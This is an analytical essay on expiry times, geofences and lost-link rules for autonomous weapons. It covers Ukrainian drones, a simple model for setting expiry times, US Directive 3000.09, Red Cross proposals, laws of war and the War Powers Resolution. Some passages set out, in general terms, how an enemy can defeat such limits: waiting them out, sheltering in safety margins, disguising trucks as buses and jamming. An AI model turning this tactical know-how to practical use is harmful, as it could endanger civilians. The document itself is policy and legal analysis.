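At the end of July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had used a similar weapon in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. It was not yet in mass production. Fedorov had a political interest in the weapon and possibly a business one, since he named it among the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company.

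Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the Crimean tests. That is weak evidence of safety, because Russia controls the area and Ukraine has not published the number of strikes or their targets. The limits on the drones are not public either.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says a human still makes the decision to strike. This fits Fedorov's description only if deciding to launch the drone counts as deciding to strike. The Zaporizhzhia drone would also meet that standard, because a person chose the petrol station and sent the drone there.

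Statements about target classes are also hard to interpret. Fedorov's aides said in the spring that the Ukrainian technology mostly identified equipment and not soldiers, but the ZIR System software that CSIS describes recognises infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. A list of what the software can recognise does not show what it may attack, because it has to recognise a civilian car whether it is meant to avoid the car or attack it.

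### Navigation by stored images

A drone that navigates by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored pictures needs no satellite signal, so jamming cannot make it lose its way. False satellite signals cannot send it off course either, as long as it gives the pictures more weight than those signals.

This matters most on long flights. An industry representative told CSIS that Ukrainian drones bound for targets deep inside Russia have to cross a band of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and that some use satellite and terrain images to stay on course. Russia has adopted the same approach for its long-range Geran attack drones, using images from Google's maps, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026).

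The same pictures could make a geofence work under jamming. In the earlier example, a munition that drifted by 1 km an hour could safely use only 4% of its ten-kilometre square after four hours. If it instead recognised a landmark every five minutes and fixed its position to within 50 metres each time, its error would never exceed about 130 metres, and about 95% of the square would remain usable throughout its flight.

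Fog, darkness and snow can hide the landmarks, and shelling can destroy them. If the software confuses one village with another, its estimated position jumps by kilometres with no sign of an error, much as it would with false satellite signals. A careful designer would have the drone stop attacking when it has gone too long without reliably matching a landmark. That would prevent some attacks in bad weather, when an army may most want to use a drone that needs no pilot.

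Adding a boundary otherwise requires little extra, because a drone that navigates this way already carries the camera, the computer and the pictures. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had all three, so whoever programmed them to find a petrol station could have marked it as a place they must not attack.

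## How tight should the limits be?

A commander who gives a weapon an expiry time has to choose how many hours to allow. A simple model shows what that choice depends on. Its rates are examples rather than measurements, and a real commander would have to guess them.

### How stale time grows

Suppose that orders become stale at a constant rate of *λ* per hour and never become valid again. With *λ* = 0.01, an order that is still valid has about a 1% chance of becoming stale in the next hour, however old it is, and on average it stays valid for 100 hours. The chance that it is still valid after *t* hours is e^(−λt), where e is a constant of about 2.718. If authority lasts *T* hours, the expected number of stale hours is

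T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

The part after the minus sign is the expected number of valid hours. A 24-hour limit gives about 2.7 stale hours and a 168-hour limit about 87, so a limit seven times as long gives over thirty times as many stale hours. A longer limit makes it more likely that something changes before expiry, and it leaves more time between the change and expiry. When *T* is much shorter than 100 hours, doubling it roughly quadruples the stale time.

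Search engines have a similar problem, because their stored copies of web pages become outdated when somebody edits the originals. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, derived the same formula for the expected age of an outdated copy. They tested their analysis on more than four months of data from 270 websites and found that a constant rate described the changes well, though changes to military orders may be much less regular.

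Two weapons that hunt radars show how much duration matters. According to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. The Harpy stays in the air about 33 times as long, but its expected stale time in the model is about 1,100 times as large. At *λ* = 0.01, both expected stale times are small, a tenth of a second for the HARM and just under two minutes for the Harpy.

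### The best expiry time

Let *b* be the value of an hour of action under a valid order, and *h* the harm done in an hour under a stale one. At hour *T* the order is still valid with probability e^(−λT), so extending the life a little further pays until

b·e^(−λT) = h(1 − e^(−λT)).

Rearranging gives e^(−λT) = h/(b + h), and taking natural logarithms gives the best expiry time:

T = (1/λ)·ln(1 + b/h).

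| Harm of a stale hour compared with the value of a valid one | Chance that the order is still valid at the best expiry time | Best life if *λ* = 0.01 | Best life if *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 9% | 240 hours | 24 hours |
| Equal | 50% | 69 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 10 times as large | 91% | 9.5 hours | 57 minutes |
| 100 times as large | 99% | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

If acting on a stale order does as much harm as acting on a valid one does good, the commander should let the authority run until the order is as likely to be stale as valid. If the harm is ten times the good, the authority should end when the chance that the order is still valid falls to 91%.

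Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, but a commander who is unsure should choose the shorter time, because in the model an expiry time that is too long loses more of the net benefit than one that is too short. With *b* = *h* and *λ* = 0.01, an expiry time half the best length keeps 78% of the net benefit, while one twice the best length keeps only 37%. Beyond about 159 hours, the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

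This formula applies to authority that nobody will renew. If the commander can renew it repeatedly, the best interval also depends on what each renewal uses, whether staff time or new munitions. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (Ling and Mi, 2004) calculates this interval for stored web pages. In its simplest case, the best interval is √(2r/(λh)), where *r* is the loss from each renewal and *h* is the loss from each stale hour. With *λ* = 0.01 and *r* = 2*h*, this is 20 hours. Quadrupling *r* only doubles the interval, to 40 hours.

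For military orders, this approximation works when the interval is much shorter than 100 hours. It assumes that someone checks at each renewal whether the order still makes sense.

### What the model leaves out

Weapons also do harm under valid orders, for example when they mistake a tractor for a tank. If that harm averages *g* per hour, *b* − *g* replaces *b* in the formula. When *b* equals *h* and *g* is half of *b*, the best life falls from 69 hours to 41. When *g* is larger than *b*, the commander should not launch.

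The assumption of a constant rate is less realistic. A ceasefire makes thousands of orders stale at once, and the chance of a ceasefire is low for weeks and then high on the night negotiators meet. If *λ* rises from 0.01 to 0.5 during the talks, the best life with *b* = *h* drops from 69 hours to about 1.4 hours. A commander who expects an agreement to take effect at midnight should make the authority expire at midnight, whatever the formula gives. But this doesn't help with weapons launched the day before, because their expiry times were set when the risk looked low.

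The model also leaves out what the weapon finds. Suppose a commander is 90% sure that a tank column is in the area, and that a munition would detect it with a 50% chance in each hour of searching. After three hours without a detection, the chance that the column is there has fallen to about 53%. A rule that ends the search after several hours without a detection would guard against this kind of staleness without any signal, but it would not guard against a ceasefire.

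Scharre lists several factors besides time that determine how much damage a failing weapon can do: the power of its warhead, the speed of its attacks, its range and the amount of ammunition it carries. A Harpy destroys itself in its first attack, so it can hit at most one wrong target. A drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all. A commander who needs a long search can therefore reduce the possible harm by limiting the number of attacks.

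### How an enemy uses known limits

An enemy who knows the limits can plan around them. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into its software. His example comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading played a part and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with market manipulation, and a regulator said the trader's conduct had helped to cause the crash.

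An enemy can wait out a time limit. Tank crews who know when a munition was launched, and that its authority lasts four hours, can stay under cover until it expires. Sometimes the attacker only wanted to delay them, and a column that hides all afternoon does not reach the front by evening. But if the attacker needed the tanks destroyed, the munition has achieved nothing.

Boundaries give the enemy somewhere to shelter. In the ten-kilometre square with a 1 km safety margin, 36 of the 100 square kilometres lie within the margin, where the munition will not attack. An enemy crew with a copy of the map could park there. People still draw such maps for new weapons. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its target but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

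The enemy can also imitate something the weapon must spare. If the software excludes buses, enemy soldiers can fit a truck with a bus-shaped cover. The side using the weapon may then drop the exclusion, which puts passengers in real buses at risk. Signatures that a target needs to work, such as a radar's transmission, are harder to fake or hide.

Jamming may be the cheapest defence against a weapon that aborts when it loses its link, since a single jammer can turn away every such weapon within range.

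The model gives some support to answering these tricks with a shorter life, although a commander might want a longer one so that the enemy has to hide for longer. If the tricks defeat three quarters of the attacks, *b* falls by three quarters while *h* stays the same, because people who believe the war is over don't hide. With *b* = *h* before the tricks and *λ* = 0.01, the best life falls from 69 hours to 22. This does not apply if a longer life would defeat the trick, as it could against an enemy who can wait only a few hours.

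### Secret and varied settings

An enemy who knows only that a munition's authority lasts between one and six hours has to hide for six. Keeping the exact setting secret therefore helps keep the weapon effective, but friendly troops who don't know the setting must also stay out of the area for the full six hours or risk an attack. US units drove into unrecorded Gator minefields in 1991 because they lacked this kind of information. Civilians can't get a precise warning either. An inspector can verify a promised limit by testing a fixed part such as a battery, but will find it much harder to check a software setting that changes with every mission.

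The enemy may be able to work out the secret maximum expiry time. If expiry times are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, and the enemy times nine weapons, the longest of the nine times will on average be 90% of the maximum. An intact wreck could reveal the setting directly, if its memory is as readable as that of the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

Varying time limits increases staleness even without an enemy. Ling and Mi proved that the best random schedule for refreshing a page is no better than the best fixed one. In Cho and Garcia-Molina's model, if a page changes on average once per refresh interval, a regular schedule keeps 63% of copies up to date, while choosing pages purely at random keeps only 50%. If half of a group of weapons get 12 hours and half get 36, the average is about 3.2 expected stale hours per weapon, compared with 2.7 if they all get 24. That modest increase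 is worth accepting if the enemy would otherwise wait out a known limit.

A commander can also publish the maximum and vary the settings below it. Suppose a force announces that none of its munitions keeps authority for more than 48 hours, then sets each one to expire at a random time between 24 and 48 hours. Civilians and inspectors have a firm deadline, and an enemy who wants to be completely safe has to wait the full 48 hours. The average stale time is 5.9 hours per munition, compared with 9.9 if they all lasted 48 hours. But only a quarter of the munitions are still active at hour 42, so an enemy willing to take a risk can move before the deadline.

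### Aborting or continuing when the link fails

Losing the link stops the commander from cancelling an order but does not make the order stale. If the last message confirmed the order, the weapon should continue until *T* hours after that message. Aborting at once is right only if *T* is close to zero, either because a stale attack would be far worse than a missed one or because the situation is changing very fast.

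This assumes that aborting is harmless, which depends on what the weapon does instead of attacking. An aircraft that stops flying falls on whatever is below, and a boat that stops is a danger to others nearby. Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled unexpectedly in a US Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water.

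A weapon aborted late in an attack also needs a safe place to go. Scharre recounts a strike in Serbia on 17 April 1999, in which a US airman was steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the airman diverted the bomb into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a church and no positively identifiable radar. A weapon that stopped steering when its link failed might have hit the church or the houses around it.

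When no recall signal can arrive, continuing an attack usually does less harm than aborting it in the last seconds, when an operator has just seen the target and the weapon is already diving. Continuing can also do less harm in heavy fighting over empty sea or desert, where the order is likely to remain valid and there are few civilians to hit. Aborting is better when a weapon is still searching near a town, because nobody has checked what it will find next.

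The case for aborting is strongest in a crisis before any fighting has begun. Scharre points out that an armed drone on patrol could choose a target that would be lawful in a war but that nobody yet wants to attack. Giving the drone authority to fire would amount to letting it decide whether to start a war. Losing one patrol would be much less serious.

Where the enemy jams constantly, as in Ukraine, a rule that drones must abort when they lose their signal would cancel most missions. Letting a drone continue is easier to justify when it is seconds from a target its pilot has marked than when it will spend an hour searching for one.

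One intermediate option is for a weapon that loses its link to keep circling without permission to attack until the link returns. To prevent the attack, the enemy would have to keep its jammer on, which makes the jammer easier to find. Another option is to narrow the authority in stages. If *λ* is 0.01, *b* equals *h* for air-defence radars, and *h* is ten times *b* for trucks, the weapon could attack trucks for 9.5 hours after the last contact and radars for 69 hours, fuel permitting.

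### Many weapons with the same fault

The calculations so far have treated each weapon separately. A software fault in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, so Scharre argues that militaries must consider the damage all weapons of a type could do if they failed together.

Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing on any given day. If their errors are independent, about 10 will do so each day, and nearly always between 0 and 20. If all the errors come from one shared fault that appears on 1% of days, there will be no wrong attacks on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other. The average is 10 a day in both cases. But an army can survive ten mistaken attacks spread along a front, while a thousand at once could destroy its own forward units or start a wider war.

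People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one. This is broadly right, although bad training or a false intelligence report can mislead many people at once, as the Patriot crews' shared trust in their computers suggests.

A mass attack by identical weapons on their own side remains hypothetical, but shared faults have disabled groups of machines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts that in 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications when their software malfunctioned as they crossed the international date line. Expiry times and geofences also depend on dates and positions, so a similar error could disable the limits on a whole fleet while the weapons kept working.

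Other shared faults have made machines stop. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software automatically went idle after failing to follow instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's account of what was probably the same test. Anduril said several boats had to be towed to shore because of a software fault, which engineers later fixed.

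The shared cause can also lie outside the weapons. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) describes how a worldwide failure of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Stopping was acceptable in a test, but in a battle the same rule would have taken the whole group out of action at once. If the boats had been armed and had a rule to continue without a signal, the outage would have put them all beyond recall simultaneously.

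Having weapons check one another helps less than it seems to, because their errors can share a cause. Suppose three drones vote on whether an object is a tank, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If half of each drone's errors come from a shared cause, this rises about 17-fold, to about 0.5%. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical computer network in which three monitoring programs built on the same AI model all mistake a brief delay for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment.

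Using different software in different weapons would make shared faults less likely but would require more testing and training. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that simply instructing AI systems to vary their behaviour might be enough to reduce common failures. That may be too hopeful, because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software security, cites research on many pairs of AI models which found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Both works concern computer security, but an army that buys target recognition from two suppliers could have the same problem if both suppliers train their systems on similar pictures.

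CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that the problems people commonly fear from autonomy pose little risk of civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces, partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process of decisions and checks. The Patriot cases partly support this. The day after a battery shot down the Tornado, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Such mistakes could have continued, but people put the launchers on standby. Scharre makes the opposite point from the same war, that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft. CNA's argument is weaker for a weapon that can't be recalled, because the larger process can't affect that weapon after launch.

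Information that comes too late to stop weapons already in flight can still affect the next launch, which is a reason to send weapons in small groups with short expiry times. Suppose a commander wants ten munitions in the air for 24 hours and discovers a shared fault after one hour. If all ten have 24-hour authority, they have 230 hours of flight left between them. If they have four-hour authority and the commander planned to replace them every four hours, they have only 30 hours left. The second plan needs 60 munitions instead of ten, and it works only if someone notices the fault and cancels the next launch.

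## What do military policy and international law require?

US policy requires autonomous weapons to have limits in time and area but lets commanders set those limits. International law sets no general expiry time for such weapons, but its rules on attacks affect how long an order can stay in effect, because a commander has to judge in advance what the weapon will find hours later.

### The time-and-area clause

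The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main US rule. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within those limits must terminate it or obtain further operator input before continuing, so a weapon that has lost contact can only terminate.

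How much of the weapon's flight the limit covers depends on the meaning of "engagement", which the directive's glossary does not define. The limit covers the whole flight if an engagement includes the search for a target, but it may cover little more than the final dive if an engagement begins only when the weapon selects a target.

It is also unclear at what moment the commander's intentions count. In the opening case, the commander intended at noon to allow attacks for four hours, but at 1:00 wanted to stop them. The munition that destroyed the tank at 1:40 complied with the noon intention but violated the later one. Reviewers can test a design only against limits stored before launch, so the noon reading is more practical. But on that reading the clause enforces the commander's earlier intention, so it does not rule out lock-in of intent.

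The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a narrower version of the clause:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons comply | Give "sufficient confidence" that they comply |
| A weapon that can't stay within its limits | Must stop or "seek" operator input before continuing | Must stop or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
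| Lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets | No separate rule |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters under jamming because a lenient reader of the 2012 text could argue that a weapon had complied by requesting input, even if it got no reply.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure" (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023), as does Human Rights Watch. "Sufficient confidence" is also more realistic because, as with the US mine tests, even a long series of tests without a failure can't rule out a low failure rate. The directive does not set an acceptable rate, but it requires a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

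The missing 2012 rule on lost links partly survives, because a drone meant to pick new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so generally needs approval from senior officials. But the 2012 rule made designers plan for communications failure, while the 2023 test is whether anyone intends the weapon to work autonomously.

### Does the clause rule out unlimited weapons?

Scharre concludes that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". That follows from the directive's text, at least if an engagement includes the search for targets. But this limit excludes very little, because the directive sets no maximum duration or area. A weapon authorized to attack for a month across a whole sea would comply if its commander intended that. Few weapons could operate indefinitely anyway, since fuel and batteries run out.

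Officials can set fixed time limits, as they have for mines. The Pentagon's interim mine policy has a 30-day limit, as does Amended Protocol II for scattered antipersonnel mines. Directive 3000.09, which does not apply to mines, sets no fixed limit. A drone that landed beside a road and waited two months for a tank could therefore do a mine's job without one, unless lawyers classified it as a mine.

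The directive restricts commanders indirectly by requiring them to use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. They should not, for example, set a 12-hour limit on a weapon that officials approved for two hours. Before development of most autonomous weapons begins, three senior officials must verify that the design satisfies the time-and-area clause. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Endurance is not on that list, so a larger battery might double the search time without a new review.

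In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request the waiver together, but now any one of four can request it. The waiver does not cover the general policy that sets the limits, so they still apply even if no senior official has checked them.

Outsiders can hardly judge how well this works. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about which weapons the directive has affected.

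### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The 2012 directive would have expired in November 2022 unless officials reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. According to Human Rights Watch, they reissued it in 2017 without substantive change.

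The memorandum does not mention the time-and-area clause, and its general aims could support either a looser or a stricter one. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could support a looser clause. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition in a jammed sector, so applying this requirement literally would be stricter than the present clause.

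Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, feared that the new text would be looser. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how it would prevent attacks on friendly troops. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that a host country would restrict US access to its bases.

The existing directive's termination clause requires a weapon to stop itself. A person's ability to stop it is part of the definition of one category, operator-supervised weapons, so Gallego's description of the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination" is only partly right. The directive also repeats an ethical principle that the Pentagon should be able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but a weapon carrying out a stale order may be behaving as its designers intended.

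The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 clause is presumably still in force. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

### The Senate committee's provisions

Congress could put similar limits into law, where a defence secretary could not remove them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a method of intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection.

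How these provisions apply to a weapon without a link depends on how lawyers interpret them. A timer could meet the requirement for a method of termination, but a jammed munition could not return to manual control, and no operator could supervise it. A strict reading would therefore prohibit the weapons that armies want most under jamming. The committee probably did not intend that, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

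The draft would create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually supply the missing failure rates for lost-link procedures. But the provisions rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

In *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, Price (2026) reported in late October that Congress was considering at least some safeguards. There is no sign that these had become law by early December, and a committee's draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

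### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding limits for every country. In its 2021 *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For the rest it recommended a combination of limits:

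| Proposed limit | What it would mean for the munition in the opening case |
|---|---|
| Target types, such as only objects that are military by nature | Armoured vehicles would qualify |
| Duration, area and scale of use | Four hours and 100 square kilometres might be too much, but the ICRC gives no figures |
| Situations, such as only places without civilians | The square would have to be empty of civilians |
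| Human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Jamming would make this impossible |

"Scale" covers how much force the weapon can use, such as how many targets it may attack. The Pentagon's clause has no explicit equivalent and lets the commander decide which types of target to allow. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

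The ICRC wants limits on duration and area partly so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack. Because the proposal combines several limits, a government could argue that very tight ones make up for a lack of supervision. It is unclear from the ICRC's wording whether it would accept that argument for a weapon that nobody can deactivate.

### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which Amended Protocol II belongs. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In its 2023 report, the convention's group of experts agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Later working drafts kept much of this language.

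The list closely resembles the ICRC's, but the obligation is far weaker because "should" makes it a recommendation and each state can decide when limits are necessary. Even the Pentagon's clause is stricter about time and area, since it applies to every weapon the directive covers.

Governments disagree mainly about whether the rules should be binding. By early 2023, more than 70 countries and the ICRC thought a new treaty was necessary, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one. Supporters generally want to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, and its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

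A meeting in early September 2026 was supposed to settle whether states could agree on a document that might lead to international rules on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quoted three diplomats who doubted they could. On 21 November, however, governments agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text. The United States accepted this timetable after proposing a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, but governments left open whether the rules will be binding.

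### How existing law treats the passage of time

Until then, general rules on attacks apply. Most of them appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, and the United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can lose its protection in the morning, when soldiers make it their headquarters, and regain it in the afternoon, when they leave. A tank's status changes much less easily, so a limit that allows attacks only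 on tanks goes out of date more slowly than one that specifies a school's coordinates.

The tank in the opening case was probably still a lawful target under this rule, because a ceasefire does not turn a tank into a civilian object. The attack may still have broken the ceasefire. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, governments must notify their troops of an armistice in good time, and the fighting stops on notification or on the date they have fixed. Nobody can notify a munition that has no link. If both governments know that such weapons are in the air, they can set the ceasefire to start after the last one expires, which in this case would be four o'clock.

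The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a commander launches a munition at 3 a.m. to search a road for targets. An attack there would harm an average of 0.2 civilians before 6 a.m. and four after that, when people drive to work. If targets are equally likely to appear at any hour, the expected harm per attack is 0.2 civilians if the authority lasts three hours and 2.1 if it lasts six. A military lawyer might approve the three-hour limit and reject the six-hour one, even though the munition and its targets are the same.

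The rule of precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. An expiry time that barely hinders the attacker arguably counts as a feasible precaution under existing law. This is harder to argue for a limit that would prevent half of the useful attacks.

All of this depends on what counts as one attack. If the launch and everything after it are a single attack, one judgment at noon covers every target the weapon finds before four. If each strike is a separate attack, the noon judgment has to be good enough for each of them. The difference is small for a loitering munition with one warhead but could be large for a drone that carries several missiles.

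### When nobody can cancel the attack

Article 57 of the protocol requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. News of a ceasefire does not by itself trigger this duty. Suppose instead that the commander learns at 1:00 that several hundred refugees have stopped among the tanks. The duty now clearly applies, but the jammers block the order to stop the attack.

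On one reading, the duty to cancel an attack does not require the impossible. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in the ICRC's study *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), say the customary rule requires doing everything feasible to cancel. On this reading, a commander who tries to cancel and fails has complied, as has a gunner who cannot recall a shell in flight. Schmitt and Thurnher, in "Out of the Loop" (2013), argue that people can make the necessary legal judgments before they launch an autonomous weapon. If so, the legality of the attack depends largely on whether the decision to launch was reasonable.

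Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) reach a different answer in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* by drawing on administrative law, under which officials must consider each case and may not bind themselves in advance to a fixed decision. They conclude that a state owes similar care to the people it may kill, and that autonomous weapons violate this duty because they carry out choices made earlier. On this view, the lack of a radio link does not excuse the state, because it chose to send a weapon that would not have one.

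The first answer fits existing practice better, since few governments think shells, torpedoes and missiles are unlawful because nobody can recall them. That precedent is weaker for a weapon that searches for hours. The first answer also gives buyers a reason to leave out the receiver, as the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drones apparently did. The second removes that incentive, but it would prohibit weapons such as the Harpy, and the states that own them are unlikely to accept it.

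Even on the first answer, a commander who knows at noon that cancelling will be impossible must allow for what may happen before the weapon expires. Neither the protocol nor Directive 3000.09 specifies how unlikely an event that would require cancellation must be.

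## Do time limits on political authority to use force hold?

Legislatures also put expiry times on a government's authority to wage war. These limits fail differently from a munition's because a president can always receive a recall signal. The president can argue that the clock never started or has stopped, and continue using force. The longest record comes from the War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in November 1973.

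### How the 60-day clock works

A president who sends US forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, has 48 hours to report this to Congress. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days after the report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline. Because the report can take two days, the deadline can fall 62 days after the first attack, as Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely, but may use the extension only for the withdrawal, not to finish a campaign.

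If Congress does nothing, the operation has to end. The US Air Force gave its bomber crews a similar rule in 1958, which was to turn back unless ordered to go on. But the crews could not decide whether the rule applied to them.

The Resolution also gave Congress a recall signal. Congress could order the forces out at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers but no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha*, officials had suspended a foreign student's deportation and the House had voted to reinstate it. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure that the president can sign or veto. The case did not involve war, but its reasoning probably makes a concurrent resolution to withdraw forces unenforceable.

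Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Before the ruling, a president needed half the votes in one chamber to keep fighting, whereas now 34 senators are enough. The ruling did not affect the 60-day clock, which runs without any vote.

Every president has considered the Resolution's central features unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, and in 1995 the House came within 16 votes of agreeing to repeal them. In practice, though, presidents have usually claimed to comply:

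| Operation | Start | Report | 60-day deadline | Reason given for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 29 August 1983 | 30 August | Late October | Congress authorised another 18 months |
| Kosovo | 24 March 1999 | 26 March | 25 May | Congress had paid for the campaign |
| Libya | 19 March 2011 | 21 March | 20 May | The strikes were not "hostilities" |
| Boat strikes | 2 September 2025 | 4 September | 3 November | The strikes were not "hostilities" |
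| Iran | 28 February 2026 | 2 March | 1 May | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |

### Lebanon, Kosovo and Libya

President Reagan sent Marines to Beirut as peacekeepers in 1982. When shelling killed two of them in August 1983, he informed Congress without citing the clause of the War Powers Resolution that starts its time limit. Congress responded with a law stating that the clause had applied since 29 August and authorising the Marines to stay for 18 months. Reagan signed it but denied that he needed permission. Eleven days later a truck bomb killed 241 US service members. The Marines had left Beirut by the end of February 1984, more than a year before their authority was due to expire, so the time limit did not end the mission. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* notes the precedent the law set, which is that Congress can decide for itself when a report was due.

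Congress avoided taking a clear position on the Kosovo war. On 28 April 1999 the House voted against withdrawing US forces and against declaring war, and a measure to authorise the air strikes failed on a tied vote. In May Congress funded the campaign, which continued until 10 June, 16 days past the deadline. President Clinton's lawyers later argued that this funding authorised the campaign, although under the Resolution funding counts as authorisation only if the law granting it specifically says so. Members of Congress sued, but the courts held that they lacked standing because they had suffered no personal injury that would entitle them to bring the case.

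The Libyan campaign lasted more than seven months. President Obama's lawyers argued that it did not amount to hostilities because the United States had no ground troops there, its forces faced little danger, and there were no sustained exchanges of fire. The House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign, but on the same day it also voted against cutting off most of its funding. A judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten members of the House, again for lack of standing.

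### Strikes on boats

On 2 September 2025, US forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. As the deadline approached, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that it did not apply. Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews were too far from any Americans to endanger them.

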